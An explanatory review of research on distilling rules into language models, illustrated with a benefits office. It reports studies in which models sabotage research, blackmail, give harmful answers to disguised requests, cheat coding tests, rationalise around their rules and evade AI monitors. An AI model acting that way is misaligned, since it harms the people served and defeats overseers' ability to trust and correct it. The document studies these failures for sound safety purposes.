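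- The safety training had gaps, and in those gaps the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining.

They now think that the gaps were largely responsible. At the time, the vast majority of the data meant to make Claude helpful, honest and harmless was ordinary chats without tools. That had been enough while people mainly used the models to chat. In the tests, Claude had tools and a strong goal, and it was not chatting with anyone.

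One argument against the other two explanations is that misconduct fell during later reinforcement learning, even in a model trained without the new material. If the training had been rewarding misconduct, it would probably have risen. But that run used only harmlessness exercises, so the result is stronger evidence against the explanation that safety training accidentally rewards misconduct than against the explanation that misconduct is a side effect of training for capabilities.

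The researchers changed the AI's name in a test about sabotaging cancer research to see whether the model had stepped outside its trained character. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more when the AI in the scenario had a randomly chosen name than when it was called Claude. The name doesn't affect whether sabotage is wrong, so the good behaviour depended partly on a cue that happened to accompany it in training. The model still misbehaved quite often under the name Claude, so the change of character explains only part of the problem.

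The researchers suggest that the model treats the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continues it with the kind of AI character it learned from science fiction. This part is still a hypothesis. To test it, they trained a base model on 14 million tokens of stories about well-behaved AIs, none written to target the test situations, and misconduct fell significantly, as the hypothesis predicts. However, the stories also gave the model direct examples of good conduct, which might have improved its behavior even if it wasn't drawing on science fiction. The name test result also has another possible explanation, because an unfamiliar name makes a prompt less like the safety training whether or not the name is linked to fiction.

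Adding unused tool definitions and more varied system prompts to the safety exercises made misconduct fall faster, an effect the researchers call small but significant. This also fits the view that the training had gaps, because only the form of the exercises changed. But some of the new system prompts described circumstances that might seem to justify helping with the harmful request, so the experiment doesn't show that the tool definitions were responsible.

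Another of their results counts against the explanation that training simply missed some situations. If that were the whole problem, good examples from situations very like the test should have fixed it, but they helped far less than the advice to users did. Covering a situation evidently isn't enough if the model learns the wrong lesson from the answers, or too little of the right one.

### What a student falls back on

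This suggests a way to predict how a model with a distilled rulebook will handle claims its training did not cover. Before training, the office could give the model those claims without the rulebook and see what it recommends. If the model already excuses a late claimant who was in hospital, leaving such cases out of the training may do little harm, but a gap around the 5,000 limit will matter. The prediction can be wrong because training also changes how the model behaves. After seeing thousands of rejected late claims, the model may become stricter with sick claimants than it was before training.

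Models may also be strict about rules to begin with. In *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, DosSantos DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2025) gave 303 people and a range of models short cases in which following a policy would lead to an awkward result. In one, a family earned one dollar more than the limit for welfare benefits, and 79.1% of the human participants approved the benefits immediately. Across the study, the models nearly always refused to make exceptions, however small the breach, while people became more lenient as the breach got smaller.

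These exceptions were not in the policies, so they resemble the flood more than the written illness exception. A benefits office may have no legal power to do what most participants would have done. The more useful result for training is that OpenAI models fine-tuned on only 50 human explanations made more human-like decisions even in new scenarios. Training on yes-or-no decisions alone was less effective. So some kinds of judgement can carry over well beyond the training cases, but the office would have to decide whether it wanted this kind of judgement to do so.

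### Small transformers that absorbed their reasoning

Tsilivis and colleagues studied a much simpler system, in which they could control every input. The main task was to add up a list of numbers and keep only the remainder after division by a fixed number. If that number is 3, the list 2, 1, 2, 2 gives the running remainders 2, 0, 2, 1, so the answer is 1. The lists had 15, 20 or 25 numbers.

They trained small transformers of the GPT-2 type in three ways:

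1. The model sees only the list and the final answer.
2. The model learns to write out every running total before the answer.
3. The model starts by writing every running total. The researchers then remove the totals from the training examples one by one, until the model gives the answer directly.

The models that wrote out the totals succeeded, while those trained only on final answers failed. Models that absorbed the steps often reached perfect accuracy on new lists without writing any working. They can't have memorised the lists, because each model saw only 6.4 million of the roughly 850 billion possible lists of 25 numbers in the version that uses remainders after division by 3.

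The researchers then changed how often each number appeared but kept the rule and format the same. In training, 0, 1 and 2 were equally common. In the shifted test, 2 made up 64% of the numbers and 0 only 4%. The models that wrote out their working did almost as well as before. The models that had absorbed the steps were far less likely to reach 95% accuracy, and in the two runs that the paper describes in detail, accuracy on shifted lists fell as the researchers removed more of the working. Many of the models had evidently learned a shortcut that gave the right answer on typical lists, rather than the rule itself.

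The authors suspect that the step-by-step version is easier to learn robustly because the model adds only two numbers at a time. A model that answers directly has to combine many numbers at once, and it may not learn to do this reliably from evenly mixed lists. Adding layers helped with remainders after division by 2 but did not fix the weakness for 3 or 5.

This loss is not inevitable, because the paper proves that, for a related task, a simplified one-layer transformer can absorb the steps and still be right on every possible input. The researchers fixed in advance the part of that model that performs each small operation, whereas the models in the experiments had to learn it. The paper also describes a compromise in which one model is trained on examples with different amounts of working, each marked with the required answer length. That model could answer directly when asked, and did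 better on shifted lists when it wrote out the full working.

The result applies to rulebooks only in a limited way, because these models absorbed steps of reasoning rather than a written text and had no pretraining. A language model that knows what illness is has more relevant knowledge than a network that has seen only three digits. The closest parallel is with methods that remove the teacher's reasoning from the training answers, as Snell and colleagues did. For those methods, the toy result is a reason to keep the written reasoning, at least for claims that need several rules. It also shows that a model can be perfectly accurate on new cases of the usual kind and still fail when only the frequencies change.

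### Generating the missing cases

The most direct remedy is to write training cases for every rule, every exception and every pair of rules. The office's three rules form only three pairs. A manual with 40 rules and exceptions has 780 pairs, which would need 15,600 training cases at 20 per pair. A language model could write these cheaply. Covering the manual's 9,880 combinations of three as thoroughly would take nearly 200,000 cases, but the office can skip the many combinations whose rules can't apply together or don't interact.

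The prompted teacher's wrong answers are likely to be a bigger obstacle than the number of cases, because its answers most need checking when several rules apply at once.

Adding many exceptions also makes them more common in the training data. If half of the training claims involve illness, the student may start to excuse claims with weak evidence of illness. The office can reduce this risk by including claims that mention illness but don't qualify, such as one from a claimant who recovered a month before the deadline.

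To prepare the model for unfamiliar formats, the office can present the same claim as a typed summary, a scanned letter, a table and a message containing an unrelated question. Evidence from Claude's training suggests that even irrelevant variety helps a little. No finite list will include every format that officers invent, but making these versions takes little work, and the correct advice is the same for all of them.

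The office can also collect cases while the model is in use. Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap of Distilled Deciders*, did this with a small student model that learned to play a shooting game by imitating a scripted teacher. As with exposure bias in language models, the student's mistakes led it into situations missing from the training data. The researchers let the student play, recorded what the teacher would have done in each situation it reached, and retrained it. Disagreement with the teacher in the student's own games fell from 22.7% to 14.9%. Adding the same amount of data from the teacher's games didn't improve play as much. The game has little in common with a rulebook, but collecting data from the student's own behavior could plausibly also help an assistant that asks follow-up questions, because a poor question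 leads to a conversation the teacher would never have had.

On-policy distillation supplies some of this automatically, but it adds no new claims. Ye and colleagues found that it better preserves a student model's other abilities, but this doesn't show that the student can apply a rule to a kind of case it hasn't practised.

### Held-out rules as tests

A developer can estimate how well a student handles uncovered cases by leaving some cases out of training and testing on them. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) does this with instructions whose fulfilment a program can check. It trains models on different numbers of instruction types and tests them on types left out of training. Training on a larger and more varied set improved results on the unseen types. *VerIF* (2025) found something similar after training on only five types of instruction (length, keywords, format,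 content and style). Results improved on most of the tested types, including some outside those five, but the gains were larger on the five trained types.

These findings show that practice on some rules can help with others, but those models had the new instructions in their prompts, and a distilled student does not. If the office left every claim above 5,000 out of the training, the student's failure on this test would show only that the rule was missing from its training.

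Holding out a whole rule makes sense when the student could have learned it another way, such as from documents that describe it or a reason it shares with other rules. Baines and colleagues' test of two undemonstrated clauses was such a case. If the student learns only from the teacher's answers, the office would learn more by holding out combinations and formats. It could train on late claims, large claims and illness claims, but never on all three together, and then test on that combination. It could also train on summaries and tables and test on letters. If the student does badly, the office can add the missing cases to the training, but it then needs a different held-out set for the next test.

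### Abstention

An assistant can also pass a claim to an officer without advising on it. In the illness example, the office could have it do this with every claim that mentions illness. The student would remain 99% accurate on the claims it still handled. It would handle 98% of all claims while exceptions made up 2%. Once exceptions rose to 20%, it would handle only 80%, and officers would have ten times as many claims to decide without help.

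This works because the office already knows where the student is weak. When the office doesn't know, it has to rely on some measure of the student's confidence, and a student that has learned to reject all late claims may be completely confident in rejecting a sick claimant's late claim. For a rule the training never covered, a check outside the model is safer. A line of code that sends every claim above 5,000 to a senior officer works whether or not the student detects the problem.

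*Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much evidence it takes to certify a system that sometimes declines to answer. It studies systems that sort user requests, choose software tools, moderate comments, classify skin lesions and recommend films, not distilled rulebooks, but the same statistics apply to any system whose answers are either right or wrong. The aim is to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that at least 90% of a system's answers are correct in every group of cases. The table shows how many answered test cases each group needs for an 80% chance of passing.

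| Groups to certify | True error rate | Test cases needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 179 |
| 50 | 5% | 450 |
| 50 | 9% | 13,407 |

The number of groups matters much less than how close the true error rate is to the permitted 10%. If 2% of claims are illness exceptions, the office's four thousand past claims would include only about 80 of them, too few to certify even that one group under the conditions in the first row. Collecting the 179 needed would take about 9,000 claims.

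The office could merge illness claims with ordinary ones and get a certificate sooner, but the certificate would then not show that the student fails on illness claims. Keeping meaningful groups separate, however, can reduce the share of requests that the system can answer under a certificate. Priye and colleagues found that forbidding merges across subject areas lowered this share by between 17 and 25 percentage points on one set of requests.

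### Which shifts a monitor can catch

A certificate applies only to the mix of cases that produced it. Priye and colleagues tested what happens when the mix changes, using a system that sorts requests into categories and is meant to abstain on requests that fit none of them. When these out-of-scope requests rose to 30% of the total, the precision of the old settings (the share of answers that were correct) fell to 75.3%. The researchers then tried to repair the system. They also tested a change in which the requests looked the same but some previously correct answers became wrong.

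| Change | Repair | Precision | Share of requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of requests out of scope | Reweight old test cases using the true new frequencies | 93.5% | 45.5% |
| 30% of requests out of scope | Reweight using estimated frequencies | 86.7% | 68.7% |
| 5% shift in which answers are right | Recalibrate on newly labelled cases | 91.3% | 51.7% |
| 10% shift in which answers are right | Recalibrate on newly labelled cases | No answers given | 0% |

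A rise in illness claims is like the change in the first two rows. The office can see it without checking any advice, because a jump from 2 illness claims in a hundred to 20 is obvious. It can then recalculate the student's accuracy from the results it already has. The repair still greatly reduces coverage.

The other kind of change might happen if a clinic began selling false medical certificates. The claims would look the same as before, but excusing them would now often be wrong. Counting the types of claim wouldn't reveal this, and reweighting old cases wouldn't help. Officers would need to investigate a sample of new claims, and even that can be slow. The researchers' monitor, which checked the correct answers for 5% of requests, detected a 2.5% shift within 2,000 probes only 11.3% of the time.

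The office can check a distilled rulebook for coverage gaps more easily because it still has the teacher, the model with the rulebook in its prompt. It can send the teacher a sample of each week's claims and compare its advice with the student's, rule by rule. With 1,000 claims a week and a 5% sample, it would compare 50 claims. If 20% of them were illness exceptions, the student would get about six of those ten wrong, and the pattern would show up in the first week. At the old rate of 2%, the sample would include one illness exception a week, so the office would do better to pick out illness claims deliberately. The comparison can't detect mistakes that the teacher and student share, so it would miss the false certificates, which both would accept.

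## Whether the rules last when prompts, training or the rules change

Even if the benefits office trains its assistant well, the assistant can later stop applying the rules correctly. This could happen if an officer pastes the rulebook back into the prompt, the office trains the model further on another task, or the rules change.

### Putting the rulebook back in the prompt

A developer may well put the rulebook in the prompt without knowing that the model has already learned it, and an officer may include it to get exact quotations. *When Context Returns* tested the effect of giving students trained by on-policy context distillation the context that their teacher had used. The 14 settings covered medical questions, spotting harmful text, two puzzle games and mathematics, and in eight of them the context made the student less accurate.

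The researchers also measured context harm, the share of cases the student gets right without the context but wrong with it. The table shows five of the settings. All figures are percentages, and the scores measure correct answers or games won.

| Student and task | Score without context | Score with context | Context harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, medical questions | 74.8 | 65.3 | 15.7 |
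| Qwen2.5-7B, medical questions | 58.9 | 63.8 | 11.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, FrozenLake game | 63.8 | 52.6 | 41.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Sokoban game | 51.0 | 32.8 | 35.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, FrozenLake game | 73.4 | 86.5 | 5.6 |

Before training, Llama-3.2-3B scored 73.2% with the same medical prompt, so distillation made it worse at using a prompt it had handled well. An average score can hide errors that the context introduces. The context raised the Qwen2.5-7B student's score by almost five points, but it also made the student miss about 12% of the questions it had been answering correctly.

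Some of these effects are weaker than they look. In the tests on medical questions and harmful text, the context lowered accuracy in five of eight settings, but four of those drops were about two points or less and could be chance. The harm figures for the games also include luck, because the student chose its moves partly at random and played each game once. If winning at FrozenLake were pure luck, a student that won 52.6% of its games with the context would lose about 47% of the games it had won without it, not far from the 41.2% in the table. The fall from 51.0% to 32.8% on Sokoban is harder to explain by luck.

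Using a larger student model may not help. With the same teacher, larger students had more context harm on the harmful-text task. They also wrote longer answers, which the researchers suspect gives small differences more room to build up.

### What the training loss leaves out

The distillation loss scores only the student's answer without the rulebook. The same weights also produce its answer with the rulebook, so training changes that answer too, but the loss doesn't correct it. The effects of the training and the rulebook might add up, though the researchers don't test this. An assistant that has learned to be strict about large claims might become even stricter when the rule is also in its prompt, and start referring claims for 4,800.

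The obvious remedy is to train the student to match the teacher both with and without the rulebook. The researchers tried this on medical questions with Llama-3.1-8B. Accuracy with the context dropped to about 66% early in training before recovering, and accuracy without the context rose more slowly than with any other method they compared. They point out that if a teacher divides its probability between several answers, the student can settle on one when it has the rulebook and another when it doesn't. The student then contradicts itself while staying fairly close to the teacher both times.

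### No-Context Anchoring

Their own remedy, No-Context Anchoring, compares the student's two answers directly. It adds a second term to the loss:

total loss = distillation loss + β × KL(student without context ‖ student with context)

The weight β was 0.5 in most settings. The program treats the answer without the context as a fixed target, so the new term pulls only the answer with the context towards it. When the researchers let the term change both answers, most of the benefit disappeared. The method needs one extra pass through the model per training step.

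Suppose the benefits assistant refers a claim for 5,400 with probability 0.95 when it has no rulebook and 0.80 when it has one. The added term is

0.95 ln(0.95/0.80) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.20) ≈ 0.1633 − 0.0693 ≈ 0.094 nats.

This also limits how much the rulebook can change the student's behaviour. On average over the cases, the change in the probability of any outcome is at most

√(½ × average KL).

For this one claim, the limit is √0.047, or about 0.22, and the actual change is 0.15. To guarantee an average change of no more than one percentage point, the average KL would have to be at most 0.0002 nats.

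For the same five students, anchoring reduced context harm in 12 of the 14 settings, and by an average of 7.2 percentage points across all 14.

| Student and task | Score without context | Score with context | Context harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, medical questions | 74.7 | 75.3 | 1.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, medical questions | 62.5 | 61.8 | 7.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, FrozenLake game | 69.5 | 65.4 | 19.7 |
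| Qwen3-1.7B, Sokoban game | 52.6 | 53.6 | 2.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, FrozenLake game | 74.5 | 70.1 | 13.3 |

The student in the last row is an exception. Without anchoring, it won 86.5% of its games when it had the context, because the context still contained useful advice it had not learned. Anchoring taught it to play as if the advice weren't there, and its win rate with the context fell by 16.4 points. Each result comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences may not replicate.

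Anchoring may also cause trouble when the rules change. It trains a model to give the same answer with or without the rulebook, and the tests restored only the text the student had learned from, never an edited version. If the office raised its limit to 6,000 and supplied the new rulebook, an anchored assistant might be more likely than an ordinary one to keep referring claims for 5,500. Until someone tests this, anchoring looks safest for rules the office doesn't expect to revise.

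### Later training that rewards breaking the rules

Developers often keep training a model after it has learned a rulebook, and the later training may reward something other than following the rules. For example, an office might reward its assistant for closing claims quickly, even if following the rules means referring some claims to a senior officer, which takes longer.

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, studied an extreme case of this. They taught OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b a constitution with five rules: avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, favour America, and prefer six particular cheeses. The last two are easy to measure because the model had no such preferences before. The researchers trained it on 25 million tokens of generated documents about the constitution, then used context distillation with filtered answers, then reinforcement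 learning in which another model judged whether each answer followed the constitution. Afterwards, the model almost always chose the listed cheeses and American companies.

They then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for answering harmful requests, but only when the requests were disguised in a particular way. The table shows how often the models gave seriously harmful answers to disguised requests that were not used in training.

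| Model | Before this training | After 60 steps | After 120 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 8% | 82% | 92% |
| With constitution training | 1% or less | 60% | 85–91% |
| With constitution training, and still rewarded for following the constitution on other requests | 1% or less | 16–32% | 57–73% |

The constitution training slowed the change but didn't prevent it, and the rule against harm doesn't seem to have caused the slowdown. When the researchers left that rule out of the constitution and kept everything else the same, the model reached 59% after 60 steps, within the 55% to 64% range of the models that had learned the rule.

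Putting the constitution back in the prompt lowered the rate of harmful answers in all 12 trained models the researchers tested, but most of the increase remained. An office that found its assistant had drifted therefore couldn't count on fixing it by adding the rulebook to the prompt.

The constitution-trained models retained their rules. In 92% of their harmful answers after 120 steps, they first reasoned that the rules didn't apply, for instance because a crime wasn't violent. The figure for gpt-oss-20b was 34%. A benefits assistant under similar pressure might treat a claim for 5,150 as "effectively" below the limit. Developers can at least look for these excuses in the written reasoning.

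In a second experiment, the models were trained on coding tasks that they could pass by cheating. On one benchmark, gpt-oss-20b's cheating rate rose from 3% to 38%. The constitution-trained models also learned to cheat, despite the constitution's rule against gaming evaluations. Adding questions about the constitution to the training, with rewards for good answers, made no difference. On another coding benchmark, AI monitors caught a smaller share of the constitution-trained models' cheating than of gpt-oss-20b's.

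The models did keep some of what they had learned. After the coding training, they still cheated about half as often as gpt-oss-20b on short writing tasks, which were unlike the tasks that had rewarded cheating. After the training on harmful requests, gpt-oss-20b lied more often under pressure, while the constitution-trained models hardly changed. The preference for certain cheeses mostly lasted through both kinds of training, but the preference for America often weakened, even when the later training didn't reward breaking any rule. A developer has to test each rule again after any further training, because one rule can weaken while another from the same document lasts.

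### Whether reasons made the rules last

Khursheed and colleagues wrote three versions of the constitution. One stated the rules without reasons, another said the model must follow them because they were in its constitution, and a third derived the other four rules from the one about favouring America. After the later training, the models did about equally badly and argued their way around the rules about equally often.

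This is evidence against the hope that training a model on the reason for a rule will make it keep following the rule. But the reason given in the third constitution for avoiding harm is that America's lead in AI depends on the world trusting American AI, which has little to do with why harm is bad. A constitution that explained how harm affects victims might have worked better. The researchers also trained only one model on each version, and all three started from the same 20-billion-parameter model.

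The later training was deliberately artificial as well. Half of the requests in each batch had the disguise, and every coding task allowed cheating. Ordinary training would rarely reward misconduct so consistently. The results are therefore better evidence that later training can override internalised rules than of how quickly this would happen in practice.

### Later training that agrees with the rules

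The more encouraging results come from training that doesn't oppose the rules. Kutasov and colleagues prepared four versions of a small Claude model. One had only general training, and the other three were also trained on documents about the constitution, then on different sets of conversations. All four then went through reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. The versions trained on documents kept their advantage to the end, and the researchers concluded that the two kinds of training reinforced each other.

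They don't fully understand why the reinforcement learning improved the models' recall of the constitution but not their answers to open-ended questions about values. A developer who tested only recall after further training could conclude that the model had absorbed the rules more deeply even though its judgement had not changed.

This doesn't contradict the results on gpt-oss-20b, because the later training rewarded the conduct that the documents had taught. Khursheed and colleagues suggest that this may be why earlier studies found that character training lasts. Cho and colleagues' models also kept their advantage on the blackmail test after further training on unrelated tasks, which neither rewarded nor punished blackmail. Internalised rules seem fairly likely to survive training that reinforces them or is unrelated to them, though the weakened preference for America shows that this isn't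 guaranteed.

### A few conflicting examples

It may take very little opposing data to change a model's behaviour. In Baines and colleagues' invented world of sea traders, 164 examples that favoured the lowest price were enough to turn a model away from its charter. The other 8,028 examples gave the same answer under both policies, so every example that showed the model which policy to follow when they conflicted favoured the lowest price. That makes the result less surprising, but it is still worrying because the model had already read so much about the charter. The effect also worked in reverse. A model trained on documents about seeking the lowest price chose it 92% of the time, but only 46% of the time after training on the same number of examples favouring the charter.

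More documents didn't solve the problem. The researchers tried models of up to 110 billion parameters and up to a billion tokens of documents, and found that the mix of later examples affected behaviour more than even large changes in the number of documents. The conflicting examples also made the model follow the charter less often as the extra cost of doing so rose, whereas cost had made little difference before. A test with only small price differences could have missed most of this change.

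The method of later training also mattered. A model that had read about the charter and then learned to imitate correct answers on examples that fit both policies followed the charter about 34 percentage points more often than a control model. With reinforcement learning instead of imitation, the difference was only about 8 points. A version that reasoned before answering sometimes quoted the charter word for word but still chose the cheapest crew.

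Most of these experiments were single training runs in one simple invented setting. However, the charter's arbitrary rules resemble the benefits office's limit of 5,000 more than a rule against blackmail does.

### Revising a rule

When a rule changes, some of the old training data conflicts with it. Suppose the office raises its referral limit from 5,000 to 6,000. Perhaps 60 of its four thousand past claims are for amounts between the two limits, and the correct advice changes only for those. If the office reuses its old training set, 98.5% of the answers are still right, but the 60 examples that could teach the model the new limit teach it the old one instead.

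The office can fix this by having a teacher with the new rulebook answer the 60 claims again. Records that didn't come from the teacher, such as officers' own decisions, are harder to correct. *ARGUS* (2026) deals with this problem in advertising, where a moderation model must learn a new policy while most of its labelled examples follow the old one. The researchers warn that outdated labels can outweigh the new ones in training. Their method first trains the model on a mix of reliable new examples and selected old ones, then has the model challenge labels that no longer fit the policy.

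Training only on the 60 changed claims would cause the opposite problem. The assistant would see 60 large claims in a row that didn't need a senior officer, and might stop referring claims for 8,000. To prevent this, the office can mix in old cases whose answers are still correct, which researchers call replay. *PolicyMem* (2026) combines the two sets when it adds new policies to a model:

loss = (1 − α) × loss on new examples + α × loss on old examples

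With α at 0.5, the 60 changed claims would count as much in total as all the old cases. *PolicyMem* also stores each policy in its own memory entry, and adding a policy leaves the existing entries in place.

The office must also decide which model to train. The easiest choice is to continue from the current assistant, give it the new rulebook, and distil its answers into the next version. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Context Distillation as Latent Memory Management*, work out what this would produce if every round of training succeeded perfectly:

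first student = original model with the old rulebook in its prompt

second student = first student with the new rulebook in its prompt = original model with both rulebooks in its prompt

The second student would behave as if it had two rulebooks, one with a limit of 5,000 and the other with a limit of 6,000. In practice, training is never perfect and the newer text usually overwrites much of the older text, but nothing in the method indicates which limit is current. The new rulebook should therefore state that it replaces the old one. A cleaner solution is to start again from the model before it learned any rulebook, although the office would have to repeat any other training it had done since.

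Whichever model the office chooses, it would need to test claims for 5,500, where the advice should change, and claims for 4,800 and 6,400, where it should not. It should also retest the rules about lateness and illness, which the revision didn't touch.

### Overriding the old rule in the prompt

Instead of waiting for retraining, the office could add a line to the prompt saying that the referral limit is now 6,000, and hope that the assistant follows that line rather than the old limit it learned in training.

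Wang and colleagues tested something similar, called policy override. They changed the conditions or tool-choice rules of a policy that models had internalised, then put the changed version in the prompt. Models trained with all three stages of their method followed it better than models trained in simpler ways, so how a developer trains in the old rule affects how easily a prompt can replace it later. But a comparison between training methods doesn't show that an override is reliable enough to use, and putting even an unchanged rulebook in the prompt can disturb a distilled model. The office should test the line on claims between 5,000 and 6,000 before relying on it.

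Overrides also add up, so after a few years of amendments the prompt could contain a dozen corrections to a rulebook it doesn't include. An officer reading the prompt would have trouble working out the current rules.

A model trained to read its rules from the prompt has less to unlearn when the rules change. *BabelSafe* (2026) describes a guard model, BabelGuard-7B, that was trained on one set of rules and then a second, and always has the relevant rules in its prompt. After the update, its F1 score on users' requests was 0.97 for both sets. On models' responses, it was 0.66 for the old rules and 0.67 for the new ones. The update doesn't seem to have made the model forget the old rules, though the model caught only about half of the violating responses under either set.

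### A separate adapter for each document

A developer can also keep old and new rules apart by storing them in separate adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that can be switched on or off without changing the original model. The most common kind is LoRA. Zheng and colleagues trained one adapter for each document by context distillation, then built a system to choose among them. They compared this with training a single adapter on one document after another.

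The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B on questions about 300 short documents. The score is the percentage of answers that matched a reference answer exactly.

| How the model gets the document | Score |
|---|---|
| It doesn't | 13.5 |
| Correct document in the prompt | 78.2 |
| Five documents found by a search, in the prompt | 65.2 |
| One adapter, trained on every document in turn | 0.0 |
| Separate adapters, correct one supplied | 43.3 |
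| Separate adapters, system chooses from three | 36.3 |

The single adapter did worse than no adapter, so the repeated training had damaged the model as well as overwriting earlier documents. With a smaller model and questions about stories, training on just one more document cut the score for the previous one, measured by overlap with reference answers, from 26.5 to 6.6.

Separate adapters avoid this, but using them scored far lower than putting the text in the prompt, even when the system had the correct adapter. An office that could afford the longer prompt would get better answers by using it.

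The system chooses an adapter in three steps.

1. A search compares the question with the text of each document and picks a few candidates.
2. A small network ranks the candidates, partly by how certain the model is about the first token of its answer with each adapter switched on.
3. If the model is still too uncertain with the best adapter, the system switches the adapter off and uses the original model.

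The last step matters because an irrelevant adapter lowers the model's scores. On general-knowledge questions, the model scored 85.2% without adapters, 72.4% when the system always used one, and 79.4% when the system could switch the adapter off, which recovered a little over half of the loss.

The benefits office could manage revisions more easily with separate adapters. It could keep one for the 5,000 limit and another for the 6,000 limit, use the old one for claims that arrived before the change, and go back to it if the new one was faulty. An appeal panel could run last year's adapter to see what advice the assistant would have given then.

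The search step would be of little use for choosing between versions of a rulebook, because it barely distinguishes two that differ in one figure. The office would do better to use ordinary code that chooses the adapter by the date of the claim. The system also uses only one adapter per question, which is a problem if a claim depends on both the benefits rulebook and a separate fraud policy. Each adapter takes up storage and needs its own training, for which Zheng and colleagues generated 1,000 questions per document.

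### Adapters without a new round of training

*Doc-to-LoRA* removes most of the delay by using a second network, called a hypernetwork, to generate an adapter for a new document in under a second. Charakorn and colleagues trained the hypernetwork on about 3.2 million texts. On a reading test with short passages, ordinary context distillation took more than 100 seconds per passage, including the time to generate practice questions. With the generated adapter, the model achieved 82.5% of its score with the passage in its prompt.

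The hypernetwork also scored higher than ordinary distillation, but only because the researchers limited how many questions ordinary distillation could use. On 100 of the passages, ordinary distillation with 100 questions each took over ten minutes per passage and reached 65% of the score the model gets with the text in its prompt, while the hypernetwork reached 87%. The researchers expect that ordinary distillation would probably come out ahead with hundreds or thousands of questions. An office that revises its rules twice a year has time for ordinary distillation, but the faster hypernetwork would suit rules that change every day.

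On longer documents, the generated adapters reached about 86% of the prompted score on one test but only about 48% and 53% on two others. They also interfered with unrelated questions. When the researchers generated an adapter from an irrelevant text, the model scored 0.10 to 0.13 on the reading test, against 0.18 to 0.20 with the same text in its prompt. Ordinary distillation didn't cause this loss. Every question in the hypernetwork's training was about the document, and the researchers suspect that it learned to rely on this.

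On two of the longer tests, giving the model the document again after generating the adapter slightly improved its answers. The opposite usually happened in *When Context Returns*. The documents were too long for the model to read in full, so the adapter may have supplied parts that were cut off in the prompt.

Neither study of adapters tested rules. Both used questions about facts in a passage, and most of their measures give some credit for a partly correct answer. An adapter that kept the old limit of 5,000 when the new one is 6,000 would give the wrong advice on every claim between the two, even if it had every other rule right. The two versions of the rulebook are almost identical, so the hypernetwork would have to pick up a one-digit change and produce an adapter that gives different advice on just those claims. The office would need much longer to check this than to generate the adapter.
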